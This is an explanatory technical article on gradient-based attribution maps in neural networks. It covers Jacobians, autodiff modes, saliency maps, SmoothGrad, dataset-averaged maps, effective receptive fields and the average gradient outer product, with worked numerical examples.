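# Gradient-based attribution maps: finding which pixels drive a feature in a neural network

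## Pixels, features and the derivatives that connect them

A gradient-based attribution map is an array the size of an image that scores each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would change some number in a neural network. Researchers usually draw the map as a heatmap, bright where the score is high. The number might be the network's final score for a class, such as "greyhound", or a value from partway through the computation, such as the strength of a fur detector. People make these maps to find out why a model produced a given output. If a classifier labels a photograph "greyhound" and the map is bright on the dog, sometimes the dog is the reason for the label. Whether the map supports that conclusion depends a good deal on what a pixel's score measures. The score is a derivative, so this section explains derivatives first.

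### Layers, activations and features

An image enters a network as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green, blue) for a colour one. A chain of layers then transforms the list. In the simplest design, each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to each sum. This function is usually the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's outputs for a given image are called its activations, $h(x) = (h_1, \dots, h_m)$, one per neuron.

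A feature is a quantity that the network computes internally. It can be a single neuron's activation. More generally it is a direction in the layer's activations: a list of weights $v = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$, with the feature's value given by

$$v \cdot h(x) = v_1 h_1(x) + \dots + v_m h_m(x).$$

A single neuron is then the special case where $v$ has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. (Much of the literature also calls the pixels "input features". Here a feature is always something inside the network.)

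The idea that meaningful quantities lie along directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), a paper on language models, states that any activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength, and that nearly all the strengths are zero. To find such directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives the formula for image models as $z = \text{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d))$. Each feature's strength is the ReLU of one row of the matrix $W_e$ applied to the shifted activations. While the feature is active, its derivatives are therefore those of $v \cdot h$, where $v$ is that row. When it is inactive, they are all zero and its map is blank. A pixel map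 needs this encoder row because it determines how the feature's strength responds to the activations, rather than the direction the decoder uses to write the feature back, which people often quote as "the" feature direction.

Researchers currently disagree about how much anyone needs directions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe that most tools use learned features or directions and few use neurons. They report that a neuron in a language model contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata makes a similar case for image models in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. With later architectural improvements and the same model size and training data, Cammarata finds 99–100%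 of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. The calculus below works for any $v$, whether it is a neuron or a mixture of neurons, but a map of $v$ can only be as meaningful as $v$ itself.

### The gradient, the Jacobian and a case by hand

The target is the single number under study. Its gradient lists its partial derivatives, one for each pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the target changes as that pixel changes and the others stay fixed. A layer has $m$ numbers, so its derivatives form an $m \times n$ matrix called the Jacobian, $J$, with entries $J_{ij} = \partial h_i / \partial x_j$. Row $i$ holds the derivatives of neuron $i$ with respect to every pixel, and column $j$ holds the derivatives of every neuron with respect to pixel $j$.

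Since the feature $v \cdot h$ is a weighted sum of neurons, its gradient is the same weighted sum of the rows of $J$, written $v^\top J$. The pixel map of the feature is the size of each entry:

$$M_j = \left| \sum_i v_i \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j} \right|.$$

Take a network with three pixels, two hidden ReLU units and one feature:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3x_3), \quad v = (1, 2).$$

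Let the image be $x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1)$. Then $h_1 = 0.8$ and $h_2 = 0.4$, and the feature's value is $0.8 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1.6$. Both units are on, so each passes its weights through unchanged, and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v^\top J = (4,\ 1,\ -6).$$

The map is $(4, 1, 6)$. The third pixel is the brightest in the map, though it is the darkest in the image. Raising it by 0.01 lowers the feature from 1.6 to 1.54, six times the change in the pixel, which matches the map. Raising the middle pixel lowers the feature through $h_1$ (a derivative of −1) and raises it through $h_2$ (a derivative of +2), but the map shows only the net effect of 1. The map takes the absolute value after summing these derivatives, so opposing effects cancel.

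Raising the third pixel to 0.4 drops the second unit's weighted sum to −0.5, so the ReLU outputs zero and the second row of $J$ becomes all zeros. The gradient is now $(2, -1, 0)$, and the third pixel goes from the brightest in the attribution map to completely dark, even though raising it switched the unit off and halved the feature from 1.6 to 0.8. The derivative is correct, since a small further change in that pixel does nothing, but it doesn't measure the effect of the increase to 0.4.

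### Two products, often under one name

Automatic differentiation, the technique by which software computes exact derivatives of a program, has two modes, which *Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) compares. Forward mode takes a vector $u$ with one entry per input and returns the Jacobian-vector product $J u$. Reverse mode takes a vector $v$ with one entry per output and returns the vector-Jacobian product $v^\top J$. Neither mode has to build $J$ itself.

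Reverse mode computes a feature's pixel map. The software first runs the network on the image and keeps the intermediate results. It then starts from $v$ at the chosen layer and works back towards the pixels, multiplying by one layer's derivatives at a time. At each ReLU, it keeps the running result where the unit was on and sets it to zero where the unit was off. When it reaches the pixels, it has the complete $v^\top J$. *Hessian-informed, Coordinate Friendly Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in Linear Time* (2026), a paper on statistical sampling, describes reverse mode as computing the gradient of $v^\top f$. With $h$ in place of $f$, this gradient is the pixel map before the absolute value is taken. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, is a special case of reverse mode, as the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) points out, so any library that can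 train a network can also make these maps.

Forward mode works in the opposite direction, carrying a change in the input through the layers alongside the ordinary computation. In the hand example, a change in the first pixel alone is $u = (1, 0, 0)$. Its effect on the two hidden units is $Ju = (2, 1)$, the first column of $J$. Weighting these effects by $v$ gives $2 + 2 = 4$, the same number as before. This run scores only the first pixel, and the other two would each need a separate run.

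The choice of mode matters little with three pixels, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Forward mode would need that many runs to produce one feature's map, while reverse mode needs a single forward and backward pass. Estimates of the computation in one run vary. According to the documentation of JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, a run in either mode takes about three times as many arithmetic operations as evaluating the function. Baydin and colleagues cite typical running times of one to three evaluations for forward mode and five to ten for reverse, and warn that the figures depend heavily on the program. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) timed the gradient of a formula from physics as the number of inputs grew from 8 to 50. Reverse mode stayed at about twice the time needed to evaluate the formula, while forward mode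 rose from 2.7 times to 7.7. Reverse mode needs more memory, because it has to store the intermediate results of every layer until the backward pass has used them.

The names for these products are easy to confuse. The row $v^\top J$ and the column $J^\top v$ contain the same numbers, so *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* calls the reverse-mode result a "transposed Jacobian-vector product", and the JAX documentation lists a similar name as an equivalent. Writers often drop "transposed", so "Jacobian-vector product" can mean either computation. The quickest way to tell which one an author means is to look at the vector. A vector with an entry for each neuron gives a map over pixels for one feature, while a vector with an entry for each pixel gives the effect of a change in the image on everything downstream.

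Kim, Chakkera and colleagues (2026), in *Poppy*, use the strict product on networks that estimate surface normals (the direction each visible patch of surface faces) from one photograph. They picked a single input pixel and pushed a unit change in each of its three colour channels through the network in forward mode. This gave nine derivatives at every output position (three components of the normal by three colours), which they combined into one number by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Bright spots in the resulting picture mark the output positions that the chosen pixel affects. The picture is easy to mistake for a pixel map, but it doesn't show which other pixels affect those positions.

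In all three networks Kim and colleagues examined, the influence of one pixel spread broadly over the output. They scaled each picture by its own 99th percentile, so the pictures are better evidence of how far the influence reaches than of how large it is. They also tested its size more directly by adjusting the input image, almost invisibly, to bring the network's estimates into line with measurements of polarised light. In one example, many tiny changes across the image, each in a well-chosen direction, together reduced the mean error from 16.94 to 11.95 degrees.

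### The absolute-gradient map of 2013

The standard image map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who called it a class saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* calls it "Vanilla Gradient", a name still sometimes used. They started from a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, where the size of each weight is a natural measure of how much its pixel matters to class $c$. A deep network isn't linear, but near any image $x_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the class score at $x_0$. Simonyan and colleagues computed these derivatives by backpropagation and took their absolute values. They credited a 2010 paper by Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers.

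A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues (2013) kept the largest in absolute value. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) summed over the channels instead, and incorrectly described the 2013 method as a two-norm (the root of the sum of squares). For derivatives of 3, 4 and 0, the maximum gives 4, the two-norm 5 and the sum of absolute values 7, so the choice of rule can change how pixels rank. All three rules discard the signs of the derivatives. A pixel with derivatives of +5 for red, −5 for green and 0 for blue scores highly under all of them, but making it slightly brighter by the same amount in every channel would leave the target unchanged.

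In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, and tested this in an object-localisation contest. They took the brightest 5% of pixels in each map as a sample of the object's colours, used a colour-segmentation algorithm to fill in the rest of the object, and drew a box around the result. Their error rate was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but that system, unlike theirs, was trained on object locations. The result is decent evidence that bright pixels tend to fall on or near the object, although the segmentation step deserves some of the credit. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier chose the class because of those pixels, since a method can locate an object without revealing how the network used it.

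The same paper notes that gradients can visualise activity in any layer. The same method works for internal features when $v \cdot h(x)$ replaces the class score, either for one image at a time or averaged over many.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A derivative measures sensitivity, which is how much the target would change if a pixel changed slightly. Someone who asks why the target has its current value usually wants the pixel's contribution, which is how much of that value the pixel accounts for, relative to some reference input. Sensitivity and contribution differ even in a linear model, which has no ReLUs.

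Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of two investments that produce a capital of $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$ after ten years. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better put into the second investment. Suppose an investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. Of the final 115,000 dollars, 105,000 came from the first investment and 10,000 from the second. The first investment therefore contributed more even though the second has the larger derivative, and both rankings are correct.

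Multiplying each derivative by the input's value gives the second set of numbers. This is gradient times input, which Shrikumar and colleagues describe as a first-order estimate of how the output would change with the input set to zero. In a linear model the estimate is exact. In the three-pixel network, with its original image, it is exact for two pixels out of three:

| Pixel | Value | Derivative | Score in the map | Derivative × value | Feature's value minus its value with this pixel at zero |
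|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −6 | 6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The absolute-gradient map ranks the third pixel highest. Gradient times input ranks the first pixel highest and gives the third a negative value, which shows that the third pixel lowers the feature. Ancona and colleagues left absolute-gradient maps out of their comparison of methods because, without the sign, the maps don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

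Papers use terms inconsistently, so it is safer to look at a method's formula than at the words used to describe it. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Explainability* that authors use "attribution", "relevance", "contribution", "sensitivity" and "saliency" as synonyms, but their tutorial also uses "sensitivity" for something close to the requirement that contributions add up to the output. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution, while Nielsen and colleagues use "local" for explanations of one prediction and "global" for explanations of a whole model.

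A pixel's contribution also depends on the reference value it is compared with. If the reference is zero, a pixel whose value is zero gets no credit, however large its derivative. What an all-zero input represents depends on preprocessing. Simonyan and colleagues trained on zero-centred images, so for their network such an input is the average training image rather than a black one.

Gradient times input still uses the derivative at a single point. In the earlier image, where the third pixel is 0.4 and the second unit is off, the pixel's derivative is zero, so its estimated contribution is also zero. But setting the pixel to zero raises the feature from 0.8 to 2.2. Shrikumar and colleagues built a small network with the same fault to argue for comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Integrated gradients, a later method, averages the derivative along a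 path from the reference to the image.

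## Building one feature's map from a dataset

A gradient map for one image describes how the network behaves at and very near that image. To find which pixels a feature responds to in general, researchers average the maps from many images. Unlike integrated gradients, this average measures the feature's sensitivity to each pixel rather than the pixel's contribution.

The simplest such average is the mean absolute gradient. For a feature $f(x) = v \cdot h(x)$ and images $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$, the score of pixel $j$ is

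$$\bar{M}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right|.$$

*A Deep Multi-Level Network for Saliency Prediction* (2016) is an early example. It describes a network that predicts where people will look in a picture, and it averages absolute gradients over validation images to estimate how much each value in an internal layer matters. The network outputs a map, and calculating a separate gradient for every output pixel would have taken too much computation, so the paper uses the gradients of the output's mean and variance instead.

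### The procedure

1. Choose a feature and a set of $N$ images.
2. Run the network on one image, then make one backward pass from the feature to the pixels.
3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
4. Merge the three colour values at each pixel into one, for instance by keeping the largest.
5. Add the result to a running total. After the last image, divide the total by $N$.
6. Rescale the finished map for display.

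The choice of images matters most for features that are rarely active. If a sparse autoencoder feature is active on 2% of the images, its maps for the rest are blank. Averaging over the whole set therefore gives the same pattern as averaging over the active images, but at a fiftieth of the brightness. This can make a rare feature with strong gradients look weaker than a common one with faint gradients. Another option is to differentiate the value just before the feature's final ReLU, so that the map also covers images where the feature is off and includes pixels that would push it towards switching on.

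### Why the order of the steps matters

Steps 3 and 5 don't commute. Consider three pixels:

| Pixel | Gradient across the images | Mean absolute gradient | Absolute value of the mean | Root mean square | Mean after setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 on half, −1 on half | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 on one image in 100, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

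Pixel A has twice the effect of pixel B on every image, but its positive and negative gradients cancel out if the program averages them before dropping the sign. Real images produce pixels like A too. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball, which would have a positive gradient when it is bright on a dark background and a negative one when it is dark on a bright background. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that are always white on black, they recommend keeping the sign because a positive gradient there indicates evidence for the class.

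Software usually processes images in batches, which makes it easy to get the order wrong. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) recommend a batch size of one for this reason. Larger batches also work if the program keeps a separate gradient for each image until it has removed the signs.

Engineers who study simulations met the same problem earlier. In 1991 Morris proposed scoring each input of a simulation by its average effect on the output and the standard deviation of that effect. Effects of opposite sign cancel in the average, so in 2007 Campolongo and colleagues replaced it with the average absolute effect (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014, *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*). Researchers now commonly plot the standard deviation against the average absolute effect, according to *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and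 Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025). The standard deviation is also worth keeping for pixel maps, because it shows whether a pixel's effect depends on context. Pixel A has a signed mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its effect changes with context, while pixel B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0, so its effect is steady.

Pixel C shows a different problem. Its effect is large but rare, and the mean absolute gradient ranks it below B, while the root mean square ranks it level with A. Kucherenko and Iooss give two inequalities that relate the measures. The mean absolute derivative is never larger than the root mean square, and the mean square is never larger than the mean absolute derivative times a constant, which can be the largest derivative that occurs. Pixel C reaches the second limit exactly, since $1 = 10 \times 0.1$. When a pixel's gradient has one fixed size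 on a fraction $p$ of images and is zero elsewhere, the ratio of the mean absolute gradient to the root mean square is $\sqrt{p}$. Comparing the two maps therefore gives a rough idea of how many images lie behind a bright spot. (The mean squares are also the diagonal of the average gradient outer product, a matrix that records which pixels act together.)

Detecting rare effects also requires a large sample. A random sample of 100 images misses pixel C's one-in-100 case about 37% of the time, and the map then shows the pixel as completely dark. With 500 images, the chance of missing it falls below 1%.

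There is little direct evidence on whether absolute values or squares rank pixels better. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (Sadeghi and Matwin, 2024) scored the 784 pixels of MNIST images with several measures, using a network that classified the digits with 99% accuracy. It then tested how well the 84 top-ranked pixels alone could identify a digit. The Morris method, which uses absolute values, reached the highest accuracy, while the mean squared derivative gave inconsistent results. But the Morris method, with the four levels used in the study, moves a pixel by at least a third of its range instead of taking a derivative, and the sample sizes also differed (50 against 1,000). The larger steps could explain the result as easily as the absolute values.

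Cancellation is sometimes intended. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a 2026 method for language models that averages signed Jacobians from an internal layer to the final layer over token positions and 1,000 prompts. Effects that change sign between contexts cancel, which leaves the words that an activation tends to make the model produce across contexts. This kind of averaging would rightly give a pixel like A a score of zero, which would be misleading in a sensitivity map.

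### Features that occur at many positions

A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. One feature in such a layer might therefore have 14 × 14 = 196 values, one per position, but a gradient is taken of a single number. The method that takes less compute is to sum the 196 values and make one backward pass. The alternative is to make 196 maps, take the absolute values in each, and add them up.

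Summing the gradients of a feature's copies before dropping the sign can give a different map from dropping the sign first. Take a row of five pixels with brightness 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and a feature that computes ReLU(right pixel − left pixel) for each neighbouring pair. All four copies of the feature are active, and their sum is the last pixel minus the first. Summing first gives the map $(1, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, while dropping the sign first gives $(1, 2, 2, 2, 1)$. The middle pixels are zero in the first map because brightening one raises one copy and lowers its neighbour by the same amount, so the total doesn't change. The first map correctly shows which pixels affect the feature's total activity, but the second is needed to see which pixels the individual copies respond to.

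A way to avoid the cancellation that takes less compute is to multiply each position's value by a random +1 or −1 before summing, then average the squared gradients over several draws. The cross terms between positions cancel on average, leaving the sum of each position's squared gradient.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, offer some evidence that this kind of cancellation is common in real networks. They measured how much each position in each channel (the outputs of one kernel) contributed to the top class score of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, over 50,000 ImageNet images. They separated positive from negative contributions before summing over positions. In early layers, the two were strongly correlated, so channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative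 ones. The correlation weakened in later layers. These contributions come from internal units, so they don't directly measure cancellation between pixel gradients. But they make it risky to assume that a sum over positions will preserve most of the effect, especially in early layers. Summing over layers involves a similar choice.

### Colour and brightness

Combining the colours before dropping the sign causes the same problem. Kim, Choi and colleagues average the three colour derivatives, then set negative results to zero. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) describes a similar map that sets negative values to zero before summing over colours. A pixel with derivatives of +5 for red, −5 for green and 0 for blue scores 0 under the first rule and 5 under the second. Both rules give 0 to any pixel whose derivatives are all negative, however large. For a feature that detects dark spots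 on a light background, those could be the pixels in the spot.

Dividing a whole map by a constant keeps the pixels' ranking but removes information about size. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* divides each model's map by its own maximum, so the maps can show that one model's influence is more spread out than another's, but not that it is stronger. Before this division, the paper takes $\log_{10}(S + 1)$, where $S$ is the pixel's total over all images. The logarithm hardly changes the ten-to-one ratio between totals of 0.01 and 0.001, but it shrinks the same ratio between totals of 1,000 and 100 to about 1.5. Adding more images raises the totals, so it can make the same network's map look more evenly spread.

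A few extreme gradients can also leave the rest of a map nearly black. Smilkov and colleagues prevent this by capping values at the 99th percentile. Capping makes the map easier to see, but comparing the brightest pixels requires the uncapped values. Rescaling each image's map before averaging has a larger effect, because it gives images with faint gradients the same weight as images with strong ones.

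### SmoothGrad: averaging around one image

Averaging can also improve the map of a single image. Smilkov and colleagues took one pixel of a photograph and followed its derivatives as they gradually added a little noise to the picture. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every version correctly, yet the pixel's derivatives swung widely. A gradient at exactly one point may therefore reflect tiny local ripples in the network's output. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies:

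$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when $\sigma$ was 10–20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye on 200 images because they had no ground truth. This is reasonable evidence that the maps are easier to read, but it doesn't show whether they are more accurate. They also mention that the sharpening could occur because noise affects some textures more than others.

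The noise can also push pixel values outside the range found in real images. For example, about half of the noisy copies of a completely black pixel have a brightness below zero. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range values, and puts this share of the noise as high as 12.62%.

Here too the order matters. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that the signed average has an exact meaning. Define a smoothed model $\tilde{f}(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \epsilon)]$, which returns the feature's average value over the noise. Under mild conditions the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

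$$\nabla \tilde{f}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x + \epsilon)].$$

Signed SmoothGrad estimates this gradient. Taking absolute values before averaging breaks the identity, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that the absolute version is not the gradient of any smoothed model. For example, take a model with a one-pixel input. If $f(x) = -x$, the slope is −1 after any amount of smoothing, but the absolute version returns +1. If $f(x) = 0.01 \sin(100x)$, the function ripples by at most 0.01 while its slope swings between −1 and +1. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.15$ reduces the slope to practically zero. The absolute version gives about 0.64, the average size of the original slope, so it still measures the steepness of the ripples that SmoothGrad was supposed to remove.

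The name SmoothGrad is used for two different averages over noisy copies of the image. Smilkov and colleagues average the signed gradients and take any absolute value afterwards, when they draw the map. The tutorial by Nielsen and colleagues takes absolute values first and then averages them. A related method, VarGrad, uses the variance of the gradient over the noisy copies, so it highlights pixels whose effect is unstable. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, which equals VarGrad plus the square of the signed average. A pixel with a steady effect therefore scores zero in VarGrad but high in SmoothGrad-Squared. Pixel-removal tests have found large differences between these variants.

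### When pixels share a frame

Adding maps pixel by pixel makes sense only if a given pixel plays a similar role in every image. MNIST comes close because each digit is centred in its image. Sadeghi and Matwin therefore expected high attribution scores in the centre, and took them as a sign that a method worked. This is weak evidence, since almost any map that follows the ink will be bright there. A video game with a fixed screen layout is a better case. If the game's score always appears in one corner, a bright corner in the average map is easy to interpret.

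Chest X-rays are only roughly aligned with one another. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) presents average gradient maps from 500 test images and ten training runs, after taking absolute values, smoothing, and thresholding at the 50th percentile. For one synthetic dataset, it also shows the mean input image beside the maps. This is useful with any dataset, because a blurry grey mean image is a sign that the average map will be blurry too.

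Objects in ordinary photographs have almost no consistent position from one picture to the next. Suppose a fur detector responds to a dog that fills a tenth of the picture and is equally likely to be anywhere. Each map may be sharp, but the average is flat, with every pixel at about a tenth of the brightness the dog has in a single map. In practice, photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, so the average is more likely to show a central blob that largely reflects this habit.

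One remedy is to align the maps before averaging them. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues averaged ten maps per photograph, one for each cropped or mirrored copy. Such an average is meaningful once each map is back in its place in the full photograph. Another remedy is to follow one unit at a fixed position in a layer, so that the area around that position serves as a common frame for the maps, whatever the photographs show.

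### The effective receptive field

The theoretical receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect it. With 3 × 3 kernels that move one pixel at a time, it is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 41 after twenty. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) measured how much each pixel in that region matters by computing the gradient map of the central unit and averaging it over inputs or random networks. The effective receptive field is the area where this average isn't negligible.

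They found that it has roughly the shape of a Gaussian, or bell curve, and covers only a fraction of the theoretical field. The reason is easiest to see in one dimension with kernels of width two, all weights equal to one and no ReLUs. A pixel's gradient is then the number of paths from that pixel to the unit. After four layers the counts are 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. These are binomial coefficients, which approach a bell curve as layers accumulate. For kernels of width $k$ and $n$ layers, the standard deviation of the curve is

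$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2 - 1)}{12}}.$$

With $k = 3$, this gives about 3.7 pixels for 20 layers and 7.3 for 80, while the theoretical field grows from 41 to 161 pixels. Quadrupling the depth doubles the effective field and halves its share of the theoretical one.

If the weights are random with a mean of zero, the average gradient over many such networks is zero at every pixel, so the averaged signed map would be blank. Luo and colleagues showed that the gradient's variance still follows the same bell shape across pixels. For networks with ReLUs, their proof also assumes that the gates are independent of the weights and of the gradients from later layers. In their experiments, the effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56, and its share of the theoretical field shrank as depth to the power −0.43, close to the predicted powers of 0.5 and −0.5.

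In a network for labelling street scenes, the effective field grew from about 100 pixels to almost 150 during training, compared with a theoretical field of 505 pixels. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports a related change in a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). The gradient maps look alike across all layers before training, but after training they widen from layer to layer.

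The effective field doesn't seem to grow with the square root of depth in trained ResNets. Kim, Choi and colleagues fitted bell curves to maps averaged over bird photographs, and got horizontal widths of 64.8, 60.1 and 60.6 pixels for versions with 50, 101 and 152 layers. The theoretical fields were 427, 971 and 1,451 pixels. This limits the 2016 theory more than it refutes it, since Luo and colleagues had already argued that the shortcut connections in ResNets, which skip layers, shrink the effective field.

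Published maps are hard to compare across papers because the papers process gradients differently. For example, *VisionHOPE* (2026) keeps only positive gradients, *SF-Mamba* (2026) squares them, and *Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba* (2026) uses their magnitude. For the three pixels in the table, keeping only positive gradients ties A with B, squaring ties A with C, and using the magnitude ranks A above B above C.

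Kim, Choi and colleagues also found a checkerboard of strong and weak pixels inside the bell curve, which persisted when they used the network's final output as the target. They traced it to kernels of odd width that move two pixels at a time. Neighbouring placements of a 3 × 3 kernel overlap on only some pixels, so those pixels are used more often, and the difference builds up over the layers. After they padded the kernels to an even width and briefly retrained the networks, the pattern disappeared from the maps, although classification accuracy fell somewhat. Without this change, a pixel can be dimmer than its neighbour in a map averaged over thousands of photographs because of its position on the grid, regardless of what the photographs contain.

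## Keeping track of pixels that act together

The mean absolute gradient scores each pixel separately, so features that respond to different patterns can have identical maps. Suppose a mixed feature has the gradient $(1, 1)$ on half the images and $(1, -1)$ on the rest, while a contrast feature, $f = x_1 - x_2$, has the gradient $(1, -1)$ on every image. Both maps are $(1, 1)$, but brightening the two pixels equally changes the mixed feature on half the images and never changes the contrast feature. Squaring the gradients doesn't help, because the mean squares are also $(1, 1)$ for both features.

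### Turning the axes changes the map

The scores also depend on describing the image pixel by pixel. Someone could describe the same two pixels by a scaled sum and difference,

$$y_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt{2}},$$

which turns the coordinate axes by 45 degrees. The new description loses no information, and the feature has the same value as before on every image. But a feature that simply equals the first pixel has the map $(1, 0)$ in the old coordinates and $(0.71, 0.71)$ in the new ones. The contrast feature goes the other way, from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 1.41)$.

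Pixels are a natural unit for attribution because people view, edit and mask images pixel by pixel, but the way colours are encoded is more arbitrary. Software can store a colour as red, green and blue or as a brightness and two colour differences, and many programs rescale each colour channel before the network receives it. These choices change the relative sizes of the derivatives. The online post *Interpretability*, which defends integrated gradients, proposes sensible behaviour under such changes as an axiom for attribution methods. For example, if the axes are rotated so that a layer's whole activation vector lies along one of them, that axis should receive the full attribution.

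### The average gradient outer product

Multiplying a gradient by its own transpose gives a matrix with one entry for every pair of pixels. The average gradient outer product is the mean of this matrix over a dataset:

$$G = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k g_k^\top, \qquad g_k = \nabla f\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

The entry $G_{ij}$ is the average product of the derivatives for pixels $i$ and $j$. Each diagonal entry $G_{ii}$ is the mean squared gradient of one pixel. An off-diagonal entry is positive when brightening either pixel tends to move the feature in the same direction, and negative when brightening one tends to move it in the opposite direction from brightening the other. The off-diagonal entries are −1 for the contrast feature and 0 for the mixed feature, so $G$ distinguishes the two features.

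The three-pixel network that served as the hand example earlier had the gradient $(4, 1, -6)$ on one image and $(2, -1, 0)$ on the other, where the second hidden unit was off. Averaging over these two images gives

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 1 & -12 \\ 1 & 1 & -3 \\ -12 & -3 & 18 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean absolute gradient is $(3, 1, 3)$, which ties the outer pixels. The entry of −12 adds that they pull against each other.

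A pattern $u$ is a list of changes to all the pixels at once, scaled to unit length. The quantity $u^\top G u$ is the average of $(g_k \cdot u)^2$, the squared rate at which the feature changes when a little of the pattern is added to an image. The leading eigenvector of $G$ is the pattern with the largest average, and its eigenvalue is that average. Each later eigenvector has the largest average among patterns at right angles to the earlier ones. Because an eigenvector has one entry per pixel, it can be drawn as an image.

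| Pattern (before scaling to unit length) | Eigenvalue | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, −7) | 27 | 93% |
| (5, −4, 3) | 2 | 7% |
| (1, 2, 1) | 0 | 0% |

The last row shows a change that no map of separate pixels could reveal. Every pixel has a non-zero score, but adding any multiple of $(1, 2, 1)$ to either image leaves the feature unchanged, because the pixels' effects cancel inside both hidden units.

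Rotating the axes rotates the matrix with them. The eigenvalues stay the same, and each eigenvector, converted back to pixels, is the same picture as before. Stretching the axes can change these pictures. For the feature $x_1 + x_2$, the leading pattern is $(1, 1)$. If we record the first pixel in units ten times smaller, its derivative falls to 0.1, and the leading pattern, converted back to the old units, becomes $(0.01, 1)$.

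Here, pixels "act together" when their effects on the feature are consistently related, which is what the off-diagonal entries of $G$ detect. These entries can miss other interactions. For example, suppose the feature is $f = x_1 x_2$, where each pixel is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The effect of each pixel depends entirely on the other, yet the average product of their derivatives is zero and $G$ is the identity matrix. Detecting this kind of interaction requires second derivatives.

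### A claim about how networks learn

Much of the current interest in this matrix comes from the Neural Feature Ansatz, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2022. Under this ansatz, the matrix $W^\top W$ built from the weights $W$ of a layer in a trained network is proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to that layer's inputs. If this holds at the first layer, we can roughly identify which input patterns matter from the weights alone, without computing gradients.

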